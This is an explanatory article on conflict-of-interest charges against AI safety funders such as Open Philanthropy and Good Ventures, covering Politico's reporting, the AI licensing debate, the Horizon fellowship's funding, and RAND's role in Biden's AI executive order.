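# How AI safety funders and experts responded to conflict-of-interest criticism

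## The funders, their ties to AI companies, and the charge against them

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The field's largest funders have been Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 the couple's giving became politically contentious. Journalists, and later politicians and industry figures, accused people who warned Washington about AI of taking money from, or owning parts of, the companies that would gain from their advice. Over the next three years, several of the accused gave up shares, left posts, published more about their finances or looked for other donors.

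### How the money travels

Moskovitz and Tuna give through a foundation called Good Ventures. It has no staff of its own, and by 2026 the couple had given more than $5 billion through it, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, finds and checks the foundation's grants. It began as a joint project of Good Ventures and GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* page still describes its service to Good Ventures as "outsourced foundation staff" and puts the total since 2014, including other donors, at over $7 billion.

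The organisation formally recommends grants for other bodies to pay, most often Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account to which a donor gives irrevocably and later recommends grants from). In practice, it is barely separate from its main donors. According to Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Governance* page, Tuna chaired both of the boards that ran the organisation, Moskovitz sat on both, and the couple funded most of the grantmaking and covered the operating costs.

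In April 2023 Open Philanthropy announced a $5.5 million grant to the RAND Corporation, a large policy think tank. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, had recommended it. Good Ventures lists the grant in its database as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the money at his discretion, and he put it into a technology policy training programme and a research fund for questions that policymakers face. The money therefore went from the couple behind Good Ventures to their foundation, then to RAND, and then to trainees and researchers whose work might reach a Senate office. Money took a shorter route through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of fellows who work inside Congress and federal agencies.

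### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where the worry was doctors and researchers who took money from drug companies. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, defined it as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is typically money, and there is usually nothing wrong with wanting it as long as it stays secondary.

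In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, adjusted the wording. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement or action. On this definition a funder can have a conflict of interest and still give sound advice. An accuser has to show that such circumstances exist, but not that money changed anyone's mind.

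The committee left motives out because outsiders can rarely find out why someone made a judgement, and a serious attempt would take a lot of time and intrude on many people's privacy. It also rejected the argument for judging the decision and ignoring the finances, because many people who rely on expert advice cannot assess it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. That seems at least as true of AI policy as of medicine, since a Senate aide has to weigh predictions about systems that nobody has built yet.

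Two natural replies to the charge, "I am an honest person" and "money was not why I did it", are therefore weaker than they sound. Archon Fung and Thompson call them the honesty claim and the motive denial in a 2024 article, which the Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* summarises. People can deceive themselves about their motives, and the public has no way to check them.

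Many policies, including Open Philanthropy's rules for its staff, distinguish "actual" from "perceived" conflicts. The 2009 committee disliked this contrast because it suggests that a conflict becomes actual only when someone gives in to it, and by then the problem is misconduct. It is clearer to distinguish a situation that carries the risk from an apparent conflict, which a reasonable outsider would take for a conflict whether or not one exists. A company director who turns out to hold no shares and draw no pay has only an apparent financial conflict, though he still owes duties to the company. The committee also warned that loose talk of appearances lets uninformed people bring indiscriminate charges.

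The committee's list of secondary interests included money, career advancement, recognition and favours to friends and family. Rules focus on money because it is easier to count, and the committee did not think money necessarily corrupts people more than the other interests do.

Ideology fits the definition poorly. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone, and advises Congress on that basis, is acting on a view about public safety, which is the primary interest itself, so no second interest conflicts with it. Still, "ideological conflict" is a usable name for a real problem. One funder with a strong worldview pays for much of the expert advice in a field, and experts who see things differently find less money. Selling shares would not solve this problem, because it comes from the concentration of funding.

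The committee judges a conflict's severity by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm that could follow. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The potential harm depends on the stakes, the number of people affected, and how accountable the person is. Large donors to AI policy do poorly on accountability. Tuna told Stanford PACS that governments must justify themselves to voters and businesses to shareholders, while philanthropists face fewer such constraints, which she considers a strength of philanthropy.

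### Politico's investigation

The lasting version of the charge appeared in the news outlet Politico on 13 October 2023. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He also reported that Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to two leading AI companies: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff.

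The main tie to OpenAI was a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. The grant bought no equity, but it gave Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy openly sought influence, writing in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". The same page discloses that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

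Some people objected at the time. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI's real gain was endorsement as a safety venture.

The tie to Anthropic was ownership. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part (Anthropic, 2021). Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, who was married to Karnofsky by 2023, is its president. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares but can elect some of the directors. Bordelon added some looser links through Moskovitz's company, Asana. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Asana in 2016, and Asana and OpenAI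 shared a board member.

These ties create different interests. A shareholder gains when the company's value rises, so Moskovitz's Anthropic stake is a direct financial interest. The 2017 grant gave Open Philanthropy nothing it could sell, but it did give the organisation a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because a funder that wants a say inside a company cannot easily campaign against it. A commenter in the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* made a similar point, citing the activist Holly Elmore's view that many institutions in effective altruism would not fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development, for fear of losing influence. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and much early AI safety money came from it. An interest in access is harder to measure than a shareholding, but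 it fits the facts of the 2017 grant better than a financial motive does.

Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with Matheny as its first director. It added $42 million in 2021, bringing the centre's total for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million, according to CSET. RAND received the $5.5 million for technology policy and a second gift for biosecurity, which Politico reported as $10 million and Open Philanthropy lists as $14 million. Open Philanthropy dates a further gift to RAND, of $10.5 million, to October 2023, the month the article appeared. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, received several grants. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a public statement in May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, received $5.2 million.

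Four days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Within the week, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several more AI policy groups had appeared there, most with links to effective altruism. "Covertly" is too strong for the OpenAI grant, since Open Philanthropy had published the amount, the board seat and the engagement six years earlier. The word fits the fellows better. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying them through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask where they came from, and he called for full disclosure.

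### The licensing argument

Politico's article contains a causal argument, though it is spread across several speakers. In order, it goes like this:

1. Open Philanthropy and its main donors have ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.
2. Open Philanthropy pays for people who advise Congress and federal agencies on AI.
3. Those people favour licensing, meaning that a company would need the government's permission to develop the most advanced models.
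4. Licensing protects the companies already in the lead, because they can meet conditions that newcomers cannot.

If every step holds, the donors stand to profit from advice they pay for. Nobody seriously disputes the ties or the payments. People disagree about the other two steps and about whether the money explains the advice.

There is good evidence that prominent grantees wanted licensing. Matheny recommended it to a House committee and in the *Washington Post*. Paul Scharre, whose work at the Center for a New American Security had its own Open Philanthropy grant, also advocated it. On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said the proposal was not yet final. Two days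 before Alstott's email, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) had proposed licences for developing frontier models and for assembling large clusters of chips. Muehlhauser presented the list as his own opinion and disclosed his unpaid seat on Anthropic's board, which came with no shares. Support was not uniform, however. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that many of its grantees in AI policy did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

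The money may not have produced these views, since Open Philanthropy tended to pick people who already held them. When it funded CSET in 2019, it praised Matheny as unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies. Choosing people this way lets a funder decide which sincere opinions get an office and a staff, though it is not bribery.

The funder's position also changed. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, from January 2019, listed premature regulation of AI among the dangers of the grant. By April 2023, its head of AI governance grantmaking, Muehlhauser, wanted AI licensing. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in between, which could explain the change. But AI had also advanced a great deal in those four years, and Muehlhauser pointed to a survey in which half of the responding experts saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad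 outcome. Both explanations fit the dates, and an outsider cannot tell which is right. The 2009 committee refused to make conflicts of interest depend on motive for this reason.

AI executives' statements about licensing complicate the conflict-of-interest charge. Altman, who had urged Congress to license AI developers, ran OpenAI, in which Open Philanthropy held no equity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz did own shares, had said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

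In his main reply, Levine disputed the last step. He wrote that rules for frontier models would create "unique hurdles and costs specifically for companies that already have ...", and that smaller developers, whose systems are less dangerous, would escape them and gain ground. By contrast, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, agreed that limits on who may work on "risky" AI would favour today's leaders.

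The two sides may have had different competitors in mind. Muehlhauser's example of a threshold for a frontier model was as much computing power as $1 billion could buy in 2023. Levine is right about start-ups that build modest products, because they never get near that threshold. But a company that wants to catch up with OpenAI has to exceed it, and the fixed cost of getting a licence is then a greater burden for the challenger than for the incumbent. The effect therefore depends on where the threshold is set and how much compliance costs. Neither Levine nor his critics gave Politico figures for either, and the risk that licensing would protect incumbents remains plausible but not established.

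Levine also called the idea that the funders or grantees acted for money "misguided". That may well be true, but denying the motive does not change the funders' financial ties. Moskovitz gave a more substantial answer, telling Politico that any returns from Anthropic would go back into the couple's philanthropy. The pledge removes most of the personal gain, and the 2009 committee considered payments to an institution less worrying than payments that raise an individual's income. But the philanthropic programme still grows richer as Anthropic does. On the committee's definition this was a conflict of interest, though a milder one than some of the critics described. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", which does not closely describe a philanthropic funder whose main donor owns part of one AI company.

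Raji and Venkatasubramanian had a second complaint, which did not depend on Moskovitz owning shares. They thought the focus on extinction was drawing lawmakers away from harms that existing systems already cause, such as bias and misinformation. In January 2024 VentureBeat found similar views among founders of Cohere and AI21 Labs, which compete with OpenAI and Anthropic and have commercial interests of their own, and from Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND itself. Critics often combined the two complaints, but they require different remedies. Getting rid of the stake should help with the conflict of interest, but it would do little to change the fact that one worldview has most of the money.

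### Four possible remedies

People with a conflict of interest can give up the interest, recuse themselves from the decisions it affects, disclose it, or reduce its influence by bringing in other funders.

Divestment, or giving up the interest, is the most thorough remedy for a financial conflict. Business ethics researchers often regard it as the only reliable one, according to Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*. It works only for interests that can be handed over, such as shares, and not for a marriage, an old friendship or a conviction about the future. If a donor gives his shares to a charity he controls, he can no longer profit personally, but the charity now has a financial interest in their price. Divestment also does nothing about advice the donor has already paid for.

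Recusal means keeping the interest but staying out of the decision. Open Philanthropy's staff policy has a graded version, in which a grant investigator may have to tell the other approvers about a tie, accept an independent reviewer, or withdraw from the investigation. This works for a single grant when a competent colleague can take over, but much less well for a main donor. Moskovitz could sit out a vote on one grantee, but the staff who voted would still know that they were spending his money and which company he had invested in.

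Disclosure takes little effort and lets people discount the advice as they see fit, but only if they notice it, and Fung and Thompson warn that they often do not. It can also backfire. Ethical Systems cites research by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), who found that advisers may feel free to give more biased advice once they have warned the client, and by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), who found that clients can feel pressured to satisfy an interest they have just been told about. The 2017 OpenAI page is a fair test of disclosure by itself, since it was about as candid as such pages get and Open Philanthropy still faced the charge in 2023.

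Of the four, only dilution directly addresses ideological concentration. It also helps with dependence, which worried Open Philanthropy well before Politico's coverage. In a footnote to the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy observed that a grantee with one dominant funder may become "accountable primarily to us". But new donors help only if they differ from the old one in the respect that caused the trouble. A second donor who also holds Anthropic shares does not dilute a financial conflict over Anthropic, and the range of advice does not widen if both donors share a worldview. The new donations also have to be large. A think tank whose main funder's share of its budget falls from 95 to 80 per cent still cannot afford to lose that funder.

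## Horizon and Tarbell: changes to fellowship programmes

In 2022 Good Ventures supplied almost all of the Horizon Institute for Public Service's income. By 2024 it no longer appeared among the donors named in tax filings, but most of Horizon's money came through accounts that hide the donor's identity, so it is hard to tell whether Good Ventures had reduced its support.

### How a privately paid fellow comes to work in Congress

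The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies temporarily borrow staff from state governments, universities and some nonprofits, and their employers can keep paying them. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the act also lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill.

Horizon runs the early stages of its fellowship, selection and training. For placements that start in 2027, it chooses fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026). In 2023 the training took about ten weeks, part-time and mostly online, according to Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit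 Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

Fellows then decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them and helps with applications and interviews. The office decides whom to take. Once the placement begins, the office supervises and directs the work. Horizon pays the salary and benefits, so a Senate office can get a full-time specialist without using its own salary budget. Opportunity Desk (2026) lists base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 each towards benefits.

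Horizon has no formal say over what a fellow writes, but it decides who enters the pool and what they learn first. When Politico asked about supervision in 2023, a spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides. The House Science Committee gave a similar answer. Senator Richard Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, was helping with the senator's plans for AI licensing. Supervision is a real but limited check, because an aide who knows little about AI can set a fellow's tasks but may struggle to judge the fellow's technical advice.

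### From in-house programme to separate nonprofit

Horizon grew out of the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. In its call for the 2022 cohort, Open Philanthropy wrote that it wanted to help "individuals interested in our priority areas" gain experience of government policy work. The fellowship was for people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner organisation. A fellow could stay for a second term only if Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host all agreed.

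The first cohort cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, including the expense of running the programme. Open Philanthropy (2022) lists 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies, and two to Congress, where one worked for Heinrich and the other for a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. By October 2023, Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's three main partners on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

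Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, responded that congressional fellows should not work on issues where the organisation that funds them has specific policy interests, or draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could conceivably gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman, was more concerned about concealment. He compared Horizon to an imaginary foundation that appeared independent but placed foreign policy experts in congressional offices on behalf of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group.

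Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, stressed the separation between the two organisations. He said Horizon's founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which even then "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement".

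That may be true of Open Philanthropy's staff, since Zwetsloot also says he ran the project independently. But the funder set the terms by issuing the call, describing the interests it was looking for and keeping a veto over renewals. The replies also don't address Stretton's rule, which depends on who pays a fellow and what the fellow works on, not on the fellow's views about AI risk.

### Who pays for Horizon

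Three websites that compile nonprofit tax returns (Siviq, Grantable and Cause IQ) publish figures that give a rough account of Horizon's donors, each in a profile titled *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The 2024 total below is Horizon's income minus its investment income.

| Year | Contributions to Horizon | Identified as Good Ventures' | Identified as other donors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $11,837,990 (99.2%) | $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund |
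| 2023 | $3,930,916 | None | $140,000 from three sources |
| 2024 | About $12.6 million | None | $11.2 million through three donor-advised fund providers, and $320,000 from four other sources |

Grantable dates Good Ventures' $11.8 million grant to 2023, but Horizon cannot have recorded it that year, because its entire income was $4.4 million. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* covers an accounting year from July 2022 to June 2023, so a grant made in late 2022 could be dated to either year.

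Horizon's 2022 tax return shows no income from outside Open Philanthropy's circle in its first year. To test how broad a charity's support is, the tax form requires it to subtract whatever any one donor gave above 2 per cent of the total. Two per cent of Horizon's total was $238,760, and Horizon subtracted $11,599,230. Together these equal $11,837,990, the exact amount of Good Ventures' grant. The remaining $100,000 of Horizon's total matches the grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

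Politico's readers did not learn this. Zwetsloot did not answer the reporter's question about what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first $3 million, saying the number was "in flux". That may have been literally true, since the cost depended on how many fellows stayed for another year. But Horizon had signed its tax return a month before the article appeared, and the launch grant was about four times as large as the one Politico reported. After Skaggs's complaint about concealment, a plain answer would have helped Horizon more than the general assurance of independence.

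Horizon's funding is harder to trace in later years. Filings identify the source of less than 4 per cent of its contributions for 2023. For 2024 they account for more than 90 per cent, but nearly all of that came through National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy, which manage donor-advised funds, and the filings name only these managers, not the donors. Open Philanthropy also recommends grants from donor-advised funds, so the absence of Good Ventures' name does not prove that Moskovitz and Tuna had stopped giving. The filings also contain no evidence that they supplied the 2024 money.

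Grantable also lists $6.5 million to Horizon under 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, another manager of donor-advised funds. But Good Ventures and the Action Fund account for all of Horizon's contributions that year, and the unidentified contributions in 2023 and 2024 total only about $4.8 million. At least part of the grant must therefore have reached Horizon's accounts in some other form or never entered them.

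Good Ventures' money also lasted longer than Horizon's annual income suggests. Horizon ended 2022 with $11.8 million in cash, then spent $4.2 million in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024. The launch grant alone could have covered both years. Good Ventures therefore largely funded the salaries of the fellows whom Politico found in Senate offices, whatever its share of new donations in 2023.

At the end of 2024 Horizon had $20 million in assets, nearly four times what it had spent that year. This may be the best evidence of greater independence, because an organisation with several years of funding in reserve can risk displeasing a donor, including one whose name is not public.

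### What Horizon changed, and when

Some of the changes that look like answers to Politico's article of 13 October 2023 came earlier, and others have no clear starting date.

| Change | Date | Before or after the article |
|---|---|---|
| Separate legal entity | 2022 | Before |
| Removal of wording about candidates who share the funder's interests | Between August 2022 and October 2023 | Before |
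| Policy against donors who seek particular policy outcomes | In place by 30 November 2023 | Unclear |
| Public naming of some other donors | By 30 November 2023 | Unclear |
| New donors | From 2023, with the large sums in 2024 | Mostly after |
| Refusal of corporate and government money | In place by June 2026 | Unclear |

The separation cannot have been a response to Politico. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he had always planned an independent nonprofit with several funders, and that Open Philanthropy had incubated the project because he had no legal entity to house it and no experience running a nonprofit.

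Horizon quickly became formally independent, but for 2022 it reported just three voting board members, only one of them independent. Its officers were Zwetsloot, his co-founder Joan Gass and Helen Toner of CSET, who was also on OpenAI's board at the time. Grantable no longer lists Toner for 2024 and names four other people in unpaid board posts. Cause IQ's profile, last updated in August 2024, also lists Michael Kratsios, chief technology officer of the United States in the first Trump administration, as a board member. The later board members make it harder to describe Horizon's leadership as a branch of Open Philanthropy.

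The wording about candidates came from a Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Politico found that the language was no longer on Horizon's web page by the time of the article. Horizon may have dropped it when the programme left Open Philanthropy, or after the reporter began asking questions. Deleting the sentence removed an awkward signal to applicants, but it did not necessarily change who got in.

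Seven weeks after the article, Zwetsloot said Horizon would refuse money from anyone who seemed to be supporting the fellowship in order to influence specific policy outcomes. This policy would rule out, for example, a donation made in return for help with a bill. It is much less useful against a funder that wants more people in government who take a certain class of risk seriously, because such a funder need not ask for any particular outcome. Open Philanthropy's original call had stated that broader aim.

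Refusing corporate money does even less to answer Politico's charge. fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) reports that Horizon accepts no corporate or government funding, so a company such as OpenAI cannot pay fellows through Horizon. But the disputed money came from a couple who owned part of an AI company, and the policy may not stop AI companies' shareholders or employees from giving as individuals. The policy would have been a better answer to Stretton's description of the fellows as staff from the AI industry.

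The Chronicle's editors named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation as other supporters of Horizon. Names without amounts can mislead readers about which donors Horizon depends on. The Amado foundation, for example, gave $10,000 in 2023, about a quarter of one per cent of Horizon's contributions that year. The public copy of Horizon's tax return is little help, because it withholds contributors' names.

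Horizon found more money elsewhere. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends the organisation to donors, citing more than 50 placements, a bipartisan advisory board and interviews with fellows and people in the policy world. But Founders Pledge is close to effective altruism, as is Giving What We Can, whose US arm gave Horizon $104,741 in 2024. Donors who come through such groups reduce Horizon's dependence on one couple, but probably do less to widen the range of views among its funders.

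### The Washington Examiner and export controls

Criticism of Horizon continued after the new money arrived. In 2025, the Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* shifted the focus from licensing to controls on exporting advanced computer chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls.

The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as placements at the White House and the defence and commerce departments. It also pointed out that Horizon's profiles described one fellow who had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them.

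The newspaper's most pointed example was Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence act. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

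The financial argument here differs from the one about licensing. Anthropic is an American company that needs advanced chips, so a shareholder could plausibly gain from a law that gives American customers priority. Under Stretton's rule, a fellow paid with Moskovitz's money should have stayed away from the bill. But the article does not show that Banks's fellow worked on it, and Banks hardly needed a fellow to reach his position. The newspaper explained that national security hawks also favour export controls, because they want to slow China's military use of AI.

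Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization", and that its fellows and "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. The nine-to-six split supports the claim about fellows, at least by party. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows doubted the case for export controls or effective altruism, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The claim about donors is harder to accept on trust because most of the 2024 money came through donor-advised funds.

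The newspaper gave little weight to Horizon's changes and still based its charge on the organisation's origins. It cited Good Ventures' $11.8 million, Open Philanthropy's seed money and the staff's earlier jobs at CSET. It also mentioned that RAND's Jason Matheny had once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and repeated Stretton's remark from 2023.

### Stretton's rule and other fellowships

Zwetsloot and Levine defended Horizon by pointing to older programmes that place technical experts in Congress, including TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). These programmes are popular with their hosts. According to Open Philanthropy, 100 offices wanted one of the 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019. In 2020, TechCongress received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected.

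If Congress applied Stretton's rule evenly, these fellows would have trouble too. AAAS is a scientific society that campaigns for federal research funding, so an AAAS fellow who helps with a research budget is working on a subject where the sponsor has a policy interest. Many of the society's members also stand to gain financially from a larger budget. Whether TechCongress fellows would have the same problem depends on the interests of its backers, which included Horizon. In 2023 Horizon gave TechCongress $240,000 for fellowships and AAAS $150,000 in general support, according to Cause IQ. Horizon therefore funded organisations whose programmes it offered as comparisons.

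The comparison shows that Horizon's arrangement was ordinary, which partly answers the suggestion that it was sinister, but the arrangement could still have involved conflicts of interest. Stretton's rule would exclude most privately funded experts, because most donors fund fellowships on subjects they care about. Congress would then depend more on its own small staff and on lobbyists, whose employers usually have a more direct stake in the result.

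A narrower rule would cover only subjects where a backer stands to make money. Senator Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity and, according to Young's office, had limited involvement in AI policy. That placement fails Stretton's broad test because Open Philanthropy had strong policy interests in biosecurity, but it comes closer to passing the narrow one because Moskovitz's Anthropic stake gave him much less to gain from it. Blumenthal's fellow would fail both tests if the fellow worked on AI licensing. Recusal from that subject would deal with the financial conflict, but the senator would lose help on the question for which he most needed an AI expert.

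The same problem exists in journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Open Philanthropy has also funded, supports fellows who work in newsrooms and report on AI. Stretton's broad rule would defeat the programme's purpose, because the fellows are there to cover a subject on which some of the donors want policy to change. Newsrooms usually guard against donor influence with an editorial firewall, which gives donors no say over which stories run or what they contain. A programme like Tarbell's needs a firewall between the donors and Tarbell, and another between Tarbell and the newsroom's editors.

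Even a good firewall leaves the donor with some influence, because the donation pays for an extra reporter on AI rather than on another subject. Disclosure is more practical in a newsroom than in a Senate office, because a news outlet can name the fellowship and its funders beside the article, while a bill doesn't show who paid the person who helped draft it.

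## Three experts who gave up posts or shares

Critics also singled out people whose jobs or shareholdings overlapped with the advice they gave. Three of them gave up posts or shares between December 2023 and July 2024. Jason Matheny of RAND left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy left Anthropic's board. Neither post came with shares. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave up his shares in a start-up called Gray Swan after critics argued that a bill he was promoting would bring the company customers.

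### Matheny's seat on the trust

Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security before taking over RAND in July 2022, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) submitted for a House hearing. In September 2023, Anthropic named him one of the trust's first five members.

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove or sue them, which pushes directors to put profit first. Anthropic wanted part of its board to answer to people with no money in the company. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company created special Class T shares, which let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years and get advance notice of some major changes to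 the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, though Anthropic's board picked the first five. They have no personal equity in Anthropic, but the company pays them for their time, as it disclosed when former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in 2026.

It is hard to tell how much power the trustees have. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) complained that Anthropic had not published how large that supermajority must be. He argued that the mere threat of such a vote could stop trustees from opposing the stockholders. The trust also started slowly. It appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, and by then Matheny had left.

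Matheny therefore stood to gain little or nothing financially from Anthropic's success, but his two jobs had different duties. As a trustee he had to help Anthropic balance its stockholders' interests against the public's, and as head of RAND he was supposed to give governments advice that favoured no company.

### RAND and the executive order

These duties overlapped in the autumn of 2023, when RAND helped the White House with President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October. In mid-December Politico published a second investigation by Brendan Bordelon, about RAND's part in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, later summarised its findings in a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024). By his account, RAND staff, including a senior information scientist, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked mainly on section 4,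 which required developers of powerful models to send the government records of their training and safety tests.

Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. RAND may have had a lot of influence, but the overlap does not prove who thought of the ideas first, since many people in Washington were proposing similar rules that year.

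According to Liberty Nation, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone from technical assistance to an "influence operation" by itself recommending key provisions of Biden's executive order. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday confirmed that its staff had helped with the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes him as saying that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results. RAND has said that it made initial recommendations for only some of the provisions, and that Matheny had no role in writing the order.

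Hiday's answer fairly describes what think tanks do, but it doesn't address RAND's funding. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for work on AI and other emerging technology, most of it in the month Biden signed the order. CryptoRank's *RAND's role in shaping Biden's AI policy* reports that Hiday did not directly address whether this money affected RAND's objectivity. It also reports that a RAND employee worried aloud at an all-hands meeting that October that the connection could damage the think tank's reputation for rigour.

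If Matheny really stayed out of the drafting, his absence was somewhat like a recusal. But RAND does not seem to have announced one, and the staff who wrote the drafts still worked for a trustee of Anthropic, which the order would regulate. The possible benefit to Anthropic was also smaller than under the licensing proposals, because a reporting rule costs money to follow but lets challengers build models without needing permission.

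### Why Matheny left, and what changed

Matheny left the trust in December 2023. In a note on its website, which Stein-Perlman quotes, Anthropic later said he did so "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work.

The note gives only the month, so it is unclear whether he resigned before or after Politico's second article. He already had other reasons to leave. Politico had named him as a trustee in October. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reports that in December the House science committee also questioned RAND's influence on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that the order had asked to study AI testing. The criticism probably contributed to his resignation, but even without it, anyone who ran a think tank with a growing AI programme might have decided not to hold both jobs.

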